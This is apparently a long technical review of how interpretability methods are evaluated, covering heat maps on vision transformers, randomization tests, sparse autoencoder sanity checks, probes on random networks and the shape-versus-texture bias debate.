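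Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT by both measures. EfficientViT also ends in a 7 by 7 grid, so the failure isn't due to a missing feature map. Nishankar and colleagues think Grad-CAM fails because linear attention spreads information too evenly over the grid. On 20 pictures, activity varied about half as much across EfficientViT's grid as across Swin-B's. This fits their explanation, but they didn't change the attention to see whether Grad-CAM recovered.

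Localization is an imperfect measure of a heat map's faithfulness. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and get a lower localization score.

### Unstable maps and an uninformative score

The benchmark also measured how far each map moved when the picture changed slightly. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50, where lower is better, and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, which makes it about 90 times less stable. Ordinary Grad-CAM weights a feature map by its average gradient. Grad-CAM++ instead gives each position its own weight,

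α = S″ / (2S″ + S‴ Σ A)

where S″ and S‴ are the second and third derivatives of the score at that position and the sum runs over the whole feature map. If the two terms of the denominator nearly cancel, the weight explodes. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens when attention ties all the patches together. In support, they point out that Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM on Swin-B, whose attention is local.

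The figure of 90 overstates the difference for a typical picture. A repeat of the measurement on 100 pictures gave medians of 0.19 and 2.03, a difference of about 11 times. A few pictures with enormous scores, one of them 523, had pulled up the average. The repeat also used different code, and ordinary Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94, so the results depend a good deal on the software.

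Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09. But its maps were almost flat, and a completely flat map would be even more stable while carrying no information about the image. Its pointing score of 0.64 was barely above chance.

One of the two faithfulness scores, faithfulness correlation, was useless in this setting. It measures whether the class score changes most when the randomly altered pixels are ones the map marked as important. The average for every method on every model lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues altered 224 of the 50,176 pixels at a time and did this 20 times per picture. With 20 draws, chance alone makes such a correlation vary by about 0.23 from picture to picture, close to the observed 0.22 to 0.25. They limit their conclusion about this score to these settings, which use fewer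 draws than the software's default of 100. The second score, faithfulness estimate, did vary between methods, but the differences narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

The study also used only one random seed. Its models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so differences in size may explain part of the apparent effect of architecture. Some of the localization scores may also be based on fewer pictures than the stated 1,000. Of the 44 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs, 43 are multiples of 0.02, a pattern expected from a sample of 50 pictures but extremely unlikely from a sample of 1,000.

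The benchmark's most important limit is that it included only one CNN, ResNet-50. The average correlation of 0.35 covers 28 pairs of models, and just seven of them include ResNet-50. Without a second CNN, we can't tell whether rankings transfer better from one CNN to another than from a CNN to a transformer. Hedström and colleagues had already found that the best method changed with the network and dataset. The benchmark does establish that a ranking of methods on one model poorly predicts the ranking on another.

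### Other attempts to measure faithfulness

Two years earlier, Wu, Kang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in other common scores when they tested ten heat-map methods on three ViTs (*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, 2024). Most tests behind such scores remove pixels cumulatively, starting with those the map ranks highest. In one example, the model had lost nearly all its confidence once 30% of the picture was gone, even when the ranking was random, so the rest of the test measured very little. On several of these scores, random maps did as well as some methods designed for transformers.

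Wu and colleagues split the pixels into ten groups by their importance in the heat map, then removed one group at a time, restoring it before removing the next. In each pair of groups, removing the one the map marked as more important should reduce the model's confidence more. If it does, they add the difference in importance to the map's score; otherwise, they subtract it. They then divide the total by its largest possible value, which gives a score from −1 to 1. Random maps average zero.

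On ImageNet, Transformer-MM scored 0.46, attention rollout 0.25, integrated gradients 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11. Adding gradient information to the last layer's attention raised its score from 0.18 to 0.38. Grad-CAM did poorly here, although its maps later landed on the object 93% of the time on the same kind of model. The result depends somewhat on how finely one divides the picture. With 20 groups, Transformer-MM fell to 0.37 but was still the best method.

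Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) suggest in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that how well a heat-map method works depends on whether it reads the part of the model that produces the decision, rather than on whether the model is a CNN or a transformer. They trained classifiers to recognise defects on silicon wafers, then blacked out the pixels each map ranked highest. The average class probability during removal, where lower is better, was 0.21 for a small ViT explained by rollout and 0.43 to 0.53 for two CNNs and a small Swin explained by Grad-CAM. Swin is a transformer but keeps its features in a spatial grid, and it scored about the same as the CNNs.

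Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT, which also keeps a spatial grid, so a grid isn't enough to make Grad-CAM work. The wafer result is also fragile, because the order of the models reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blacking them out. RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and doesn't use the model's internals, beat all the specialised pairings, with a probability of about 0.1 on every model.

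### Randomization tests on vision transformers

The 2026 benchmark didn't include the randomization test. Few researchers have run the test on vision transformers, and those few mostly used unusual models.

In *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023) studied a system that finds cars and pedestrians in images from six cameras on a vehicle. A CNN processes the images first, and a transformer then locates the objects. To test the transformer's attention maps, they replaced trained weights with random ones. When all the weights were random, the maps became meaningless. When only the transformer's weights were random, the maps were noisy but still highlighted parts of some relevant objects, so some of what a viewer sees in these maps comes from the CNN. Beemelmanns and colleagues judged the maps by eye and concluded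 that the maps had passed the test.

Jeanneret and colleagues measured how randomizing layers changes the heat maps of a transformer they had designed to be easy to explain. Its patches don't exchange information through attention. Only the class token collects information from them, so the class score splits exactly into one contribution per patch. This design lowers ImageNet accuracy to 75.0%, against 81.1% for a comparable ViT. As they randomized the layers, the correlation with the original heat map fell below 0.5 and then levelled off.

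Because the same model's true contributions are known, Jeanneret and colleagues could compare them with the maps from standard methods. They started from a blank picture and restored regions in the order given by each map. The class probability averaged 0.57 with the true contributions, 0.49 with Grad-CAM and 0.40 with rollout, so both standard methods missed part of what the model used.

*GeoXplain* reports another pass on the weather model Aurora, which also contains transformer layers. But attention maps may pass too easily, because queries and keys in an untrained transformer are usually so small that every patch gets nearly the same weight, and any picture in the map disappears. None of these experiments compares the 2018 methods on a standard ViT classifier, so it is unknown whether the old ranking would hold there.

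### Patches that stop describing their own place

Attention maps of large ViTs also often contain bright specks in empty areas such as sky or a plain wall, a problem with no known counterpart in CNNs. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these specks to unusually long patch vectors. In models such as DINOv2, a large ViT trained without labels, about 2% of the patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. They appeared around the middle layers, mostly where a patch looked like its neighbours and so added little information.

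Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on individual vectors. They found it harder to recover a patch's position or pixels from the long vectors than from the others, but easier to tell what the whole picture showed. They concluded that the model discards the local content of redundant patches and uses the space to store information about the whole picture. A highlighted speck in the sky may therefore correctly show which vector the model read from but still mislead the viewer, because the information in that vector came from elsewhere in the picture.

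Their remedy was to add a few extra vectors, called registers, to the input sequence during training, so that the model could store this information there instead. They ignored the registers at the output. The long patch vectors disappeared and the attention maps became smooth. This method requires retraining the model, which Jiang, Dravid and colleagues avoided in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They found that a small number of units produce the long vectors, and moved the activity of those units to an extra, untrained vector while the model was running. The maps were about as clean as with trained registers.

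The language model in a VLM has something similar, known as attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention whatever the question. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports that they can badly distort a map. It asked Qwen3-VL-4B to point at objects in 800 pictures and checked whether the model's attention was high at the point it gave. Even in the best of 36 layers, that point received more attention than a random one only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

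### Sharp attention and correct answers

People may also use attention maps to judge whether to trust a VLM's answer. If the model's attention falls mostly on the dog when the question is about the dog, the answer seems more reliable than if the attention is scattered. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, using LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

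For each of 3,090 questions, one study averaged the attention from the answer to the image patches. It measured the sharpness of that attention by its entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated, and by the number of separate clusters among the most attended patches. Both measures had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for clusters, with both 95% intervals within 0.05 of zero). In one case, PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused when it was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, but it wrongly answered no.

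Attention contains some information about whether an answer is right, but not in a form a person could see. A classifier trained on attention features from all 32 layers of LLaVA ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time, where 50% is guessing. A simple classifier on LLaVA's internal state at a single layer reached 95.6% on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. The same approach reached 97.1% on Qwen2-VL and 73.8% on PaliGemma. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same attention figures, but the two papers share most of their authors and data, so this is not a replication.

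The attended patches still matter. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Masking that much of an image could lower accuracy regardless of which patches were hidden, so the proper comparison is with masking the same number of patches at random.

*AnswerMap* includes such a comparison, though for a newer model and a smaller area. It greyed out an eighth of each picture and counted how often Qwen3-VL-4B changed an answer that had been correct. On questions about text in a picture, greying out the most attended region changed 18.8% of answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region. On questions about objects and their relations, the figures were 3.0% and 4.5%, so attention was no better than chance at identifying the regions the answers depended on.

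### Maps that pass deletion tests

Other ways of explaining a VLM did much better on the same test. The method that gives *AnswerMap* its name never looks inside the model. It cuts the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in question is there. The value of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column:

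M_ij = p_i · p_j

This method takes 16 queries and needs only the probabilities of the two answers, so it also ran on a closed model, GPT-6-sol. But if the object appears twice, the map also highlights the two empty cells where the rows and columns cross.

Deleting the region marked by this map changed 53.4% of the correct answers about text and 22.4% of those about objects and relations. The map also helped indicate whether an answer was correct, which sharp attention did not. When Qwen3-VL-4B said that an object was present, the map's highest value was greater for a true "yes" than for a false one 83% of the time.

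More surprisingly, plain occlusion, a method from the CNN era, carried over to VLMs almost unchanged, presumably because it makes no assumptions about the model's internals. It covers one cell of the image at a time and records how much the answer's probability falls. On questions about text, deleting the region it picked changed 48.8% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers. On three other VLMs, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, occlusion and the new map were within one percentage point of each other, though occlusion needs four times as many queries.

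In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search directly for the regions that matter. Their method, TRACE, tries many sets of regions, keeps the sets that best preserve the model's answer when everything else is hidden, and draws the next sets mostly from regions in the sets it kept. A second search then ranks all the regions. On LLaVA-1.5, restoring regions in this order gave an average answer probability of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for a method related to Grad-CAM. TRACE took about 4,000 runs of the model per picture.

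Some of that advantage is built in, because the search maximises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Gu and colleagues also found that giving LLaVA-1.5 only the selected regions corrected 288 of 300 wrong answers about whether an object was present, so the method could be useful for repairing mistakes. But a search over so many masks may find one that produces the right answer even if the model relied on something else when given the whole image.

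## The randomization test applied to language models

In language models, researchers have most often applied the randomization test to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Each unit gets a description in words, such as "legal terms". If these descriptions reflect what the model learned, they should be much worse for an SAE trained on a model with random weights. By the usual scores, they are often about as good.

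### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction, and only a few are active at a time. An SAE tries to recover the directions. It takes the vector x that the model produces at some layer for one token, and computes

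z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f, a ReLU in the simplest version, leaves most entries of z at zero. Each entry z_j is the activity of one unit, and the matching column of W_dec is that unit's direction. The output x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the active units, plus a constant. The directions together form the dictionary. Training minimizes

L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|]

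The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing x, the second penalizes activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model produces the vector (3, 4). Activities of 3 and 4 on the first two units reproduce it exactly, and so does an activity of 5 on the third. The sparsity penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single unit, so training favours the single unit. The loss does not depend on whether the model uses the direction (0.6, 0.8).

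Newer designs limit the number of active units directly. TopK keeps the k most active units for each token, BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit. A typical dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose vectors have 2,304 entries, has 73,728 units, far too many for people to describe by hand.

### Scoring explanations automatically

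Language models therefore both write the descriptions and grade them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides the process into three stages. In the first, a model reads passages in which a unit is active and writes a description of the unit. In the second, another model uses the description to make predictions about the unit, and the accuracy of those predictions is the unit's score. The third stage combines the scores of many units into a grade for the whole SAE.

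The predictions can take several forms. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scoring model predicts the unit's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In detection, the model predicts which whole passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offers detection and fuzzing in its Delphi software, which is about 150 times cheaper than OpenAI's original system.

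All three tasks test only whether a sentence predicts when a unit is active, not how the model uses the unit or whether training affected its activity.

### Random transformers with readable units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The second was the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. The third was the model before its first training step.

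They also needed a case in which the score should fail, so they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The word "paper" then got a different vector every time it appeared, which made it impossible to predict a unit's activations from the text.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 units from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write the explanations and do the fuzzing task. Across model sizes and layers, the scores for the random models were much closer to those for the trained model than to those for the noise control. Measures of reconstruction showed broadly the same pattern. Repeating part of the experiment with ten times as much training data gave similar results. On the one-billion-parameter model, they also tried very small SAEs, with four active units per token and a dictionary twice as wide as the model's vectors. These reconstructed the activity clearly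 worse but got similar interpretability scores.

The units did differ between the trained and untrained models. In the untrained version of the largest model, one unit responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". In a version with random weights, a unit responded to "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company. The automatic explanation described it as nouns for people or things with authority over something, which is wrong. The trained model also had single-word units, including one for "Security" in its first layer, but a unit in a later layer responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development agencies.

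Heap and colleagues measured this difference by counting, in effect, how many distinct tokens each unit responds to. If p_v is the share of a unit's total activity that falls on token v, in the passages that activate it most, the entropy is

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

A unit that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not indicate abstraction. A group of units with both high entropy and high scores distinguished the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. These units were active on many different tokens but still matched their explanations.

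Two earlier experiments had seemed to show the opposite. In 2023, researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer language model and another on a copy whose weights they had shuffled. Many units in the shuffled copy responded to single tokens such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not interpret them. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would provide. This fits the entropy result quite well. The researchers had examined individual units and noticed how simple the interpretable ones were, which an average score does not show.

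The other experiment, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), used models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The chess model learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear classifier can recover the position of the pieces from its internal activity. Researchers can therefore check a unit against a fact about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3, without relying on a language model to evaluate it. On such tests, SAEs did better on the trained model than on a random one. A knight's position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a unit that only recognises the latest token can't track it.

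### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A related test leaves the language model as it is and randomizes the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. With a frozen decoder, the SAE's directions are random and never change. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each unit stay random, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the directions. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

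They trained all of these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and ran the standard tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 units and then used each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the unit. For probing, they picked the single unit that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified them. For editing, they changed the values of some units so that the model would output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken in Paris. The editing score is the average of the success rates for making the intended change and for leaving other facts unchanged.

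The frozen versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but these figures come from different frozen versions. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
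|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder is close on probing but much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder, which also produced the high interpretability score, does well on editing but falls behind on probing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-unit probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across both models and several settings. "Match" is therefore too strong a word, although the gaps are often surprisingly small.

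The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature falling within any unit's permitted range is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the units can't be aligned with real features. But a unit with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random vectors with 2,304 entries typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen unit can align substantially with a learned feature. When the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible 0.6 to about 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68, which is better evidence for their claim that these scores depend little on what the directions learn.

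The editing test showed very little at the other two sites, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama. All the SAEs there, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving everything else alone.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known feature directions. Each data vector had 100 entries and combined about 20 active features. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active units. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, also recovered almost none, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic setting, where some features were far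 more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance in this setting, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because its fixed limit for every token leaves fewer alternative solutions in training. TopK also did better on a second artificial dataset with correlated features. On real activations from Gemma, however, frozen versions of TopK again scored close to the trained version, and they conclude that its advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. That doesn't follow, because the comparison uses the same scores that they argue can't detect whether an SAE has learned real features. Whether TopK finds more true features in a language model remains open.

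A smaller comparison used the pictures that activated each unit in trained and untrained SAEs on a CLIP vision transformer. Some trained units in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, so even in this vision model the difference from random units was not always obvious.

### Probes on random networks

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a review is positive, from a model's internal activity. Researchers often take high accuracy as evidence that the model has learned to represent the property. But work from 2018 and 2019 had already shown that probes can do well on random embeddings.

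*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports three probing experiments that each compare a trained model with 100 random ones. The first used probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. The gap between the trained and random models grew in the later layers, however.

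In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always predicts the most common category. A word such as "the" nearly always belongs to the same part of speech, so a probe can get much of the information it needs from a network that only preserves each word's identity.

The third repeated a well-known test for "world models", in which a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In Pythia-160M, the probe explained about 45% of the variation using only the trained embeddings. Adding random layers on top of those embeddings reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was statistically clear, at about 25 standard deviations. So the later layers had learned something about geography,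 but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. Because the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the test isolated what the later layers added. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have tested what the whole model had learned.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The interpretability paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a null hypothesis to test it against.

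A random network can serve as the null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a score T, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network and for B random ones. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05. A low p-value means that random weights rarely do as well, but the difference may still be small, so a paper has to report the effect size too.

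The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error means the result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or on testing many hypotheses without correction. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as a linear probe might if the network stores a property nonlinearly. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the fourth kind of failure, the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for instance by showing that a probe can read a concept and concluding that the network computes it.

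Comparison with random networks helps mainly with the last of these problems, but the paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest. Its example is a tiny network in which two components, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. To separate them from the full explanation, a researcher has to intervene. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation based on A in the same way.

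More generally, the paper writes an explanation's error as

L(e) = E_q[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

Here q is a question about the network C, such as what it would output after an intervention. S_e(q) is the answer explanation e gives, and D is the distance between that answer and the true one. The average covers all the questions the researcher cares about. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them or ask more questions. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer everything correctly.

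Under the proposal, exploratory work can look for hypotheses without testing them. The paper also argues that the tests can take little compute, since many methods need no retraining. That holds for probes but less so for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, training one SAE took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, training SAEs on the 20 random networks needed for a p-value below 0.05 would take about 240 hours for a single layer of a small model.

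### The same cause as in 2018

The heat maps that failed the original test showed the bird's outline because the outline came directly from the picture. Similarly, the structure of the text passes through a language model with random weights and reaches the SAE.

Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons an SAE can find sparse features in a random network. First, the input may already consist of sparse features, x = Dz + ε, where D contains their directions, z says which are active, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + Wε. This changes the directions, but the same few features are still active, so an SAE can still find them. Second, random layers may create sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could compress the result almost as well as when the input had real structure. They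 don't determine which explanation matters more in a transformer.

But sparsity alone can't account for the high interpretability scores. The explanations have to predict activity from text, so each token must have a consistent effect on the vectors. Random embeddings provide this consistency, because the random vector for "papers" is the same every time the word appears. The noise control removes the consistency, and the scores collapse even though the network's other weights are fully trained.

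In the 2018 test, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heat map whatever the model's weights. An SAE fails differently, because its dictionary differs with the weights. Its units are mostly tied to single tokens on a random model, but many are not on a trained model. The explanations therefore change, as Adebayo and colleagues required of heat maps, but the average grade stays nearly the same.

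### The score and the autoencoder

One reply to these experiments is that random networks do compute something. A unit that is active on "papers" in a random transformer does respond to that word, so it is correct to describe it that way. A reviewer of the 2018 paper made the same point about edges in a random convolutional network. The trained model also has to identify the current word, so a unit may contribute to its computation even if a random network has one just like it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this for parts of speech, where the layers that failed the test still contain the information. The comparison with a random network shows only how much training added.

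Another reply is that the scores are at fault, not the SAEs. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods. The entropy and chess results support this view, since both show differences that don't appear in the usual scores.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also provides direct evidence against some of the scores. It audited six scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Two of them, both based on removing units and measuring the effect on probes, could fall as an SAE trained for longer. In artificial data, one of these two ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Single-unit probing did better: its correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending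 on the task. Probing therefore gives some information about an SAE's quality, even though an SAE with a frozen decoder can score nearly as well as one with a trained decoder. Chanin couldn't check interpretability scores in this way, because the artificial data contains no text for a language model to explain.

Fuzzing, the task that Heap and colleagues used, has a different weakness, which is that a scorer can often get the right answer by counting the marks in a passage, without reading the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 scoring runs for GPT-2 stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE units and their explanations. Passages in which the unit was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, and passages in which it was active had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number to expect in inactive passages, was right 96.9%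 of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations. On 500 new units, a version of the rule that wasn't given that number was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

This shows that a high score is possible without a good explanation, but not that the language models used the shortcut. When Chen removed the differences in marking, the score of the one model tested stayed about the same. In the experiment by Heap and colleagues, the noise control scored poorly, so the scoring model there can't have relied on such clues alone. Chen doesn't show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong either. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring process account for most of the variation in scores, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences in scores.

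Even if the score is at fault, earlier claims that relied on it, and any safety argument that cites a high average score, still need other evidence that the units reflect something the model learned. Newer measures try to provide some of it. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) measures how widely the influences on a unit are spread over the positions in a text. A unit that depends on a whole argument should score higher than one that depends on a single word, and the measure ranked such pairs correctly 73 to 84% of the time. Lin and colleagues then applied it to units used to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Most of the units that worked best responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent.

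## The texture-bias experiment and the dispute over what it measured

Until about 2018, most researchers assumed that a CNN recognises objects by their shape. On this view, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. But CNNs did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but not its surface texture, and they could still classify pictures with a scrambled layout.

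Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture. They made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Researchers have since repeated the test on many other networks, but they disagree about what it measures.

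### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture for an animal was usually a patch of fur or skin. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four CNNs in the study classified correctly.

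They then combined the two sets by style transfer, which itself relies on a CNN trained on ImageNet. The method adjusts a picture until its feature maps resemble those of the object photograph and the correlations between its feature maps match those of the texture picture. These correlations record which patterns occur together but not where, so the result has the object's outline and the texture picture's surface. They made five pictures for every pairing of categories, 1,280 in total, but did not count the 80 whose shape and texture belonged to the same category.

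Ten people took the main test. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Among answers that matched either the picture's shape or its texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet (a CNN from 2012), 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

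Another ten people, told to ignore shape and go by texture, still chose the shape much of the time. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find shape very hard to ignore. But Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reanalysed the data and found that this group named the right texture only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. People would also score this low if style transfer had made the textures hard to recognise.

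In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the participants agreed with one another at 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they can't recognize the textures. The CNNs had an advantage here, since the pictures were made from textures that they could classify, using a method built on a similar network.

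### What the shape bias leaves out

The score that Geirhos and colleagues introduced, the shape bias, is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 pictures and gives 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 500 that match neither. Its shape bias is 300/500, or 60%. Another network with 600 shape answers and 400 texture answers would also score 60%, although it recognised twice as many cues.

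In practice, the shape-bias score discards many answers. Hermann and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%. Counting only those answers gives a shape bias of 19.5% and leaves out the 39.9% that matched neither cue.

The ratio can also rise when a network gets little better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, then trained only a new final layer to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a similar network trained on labels throughout. It gave barely more shape answers than that network (14.2% compared with 13.5%). Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from its giving fewer texture answers (29.8% compared with 48.2%).

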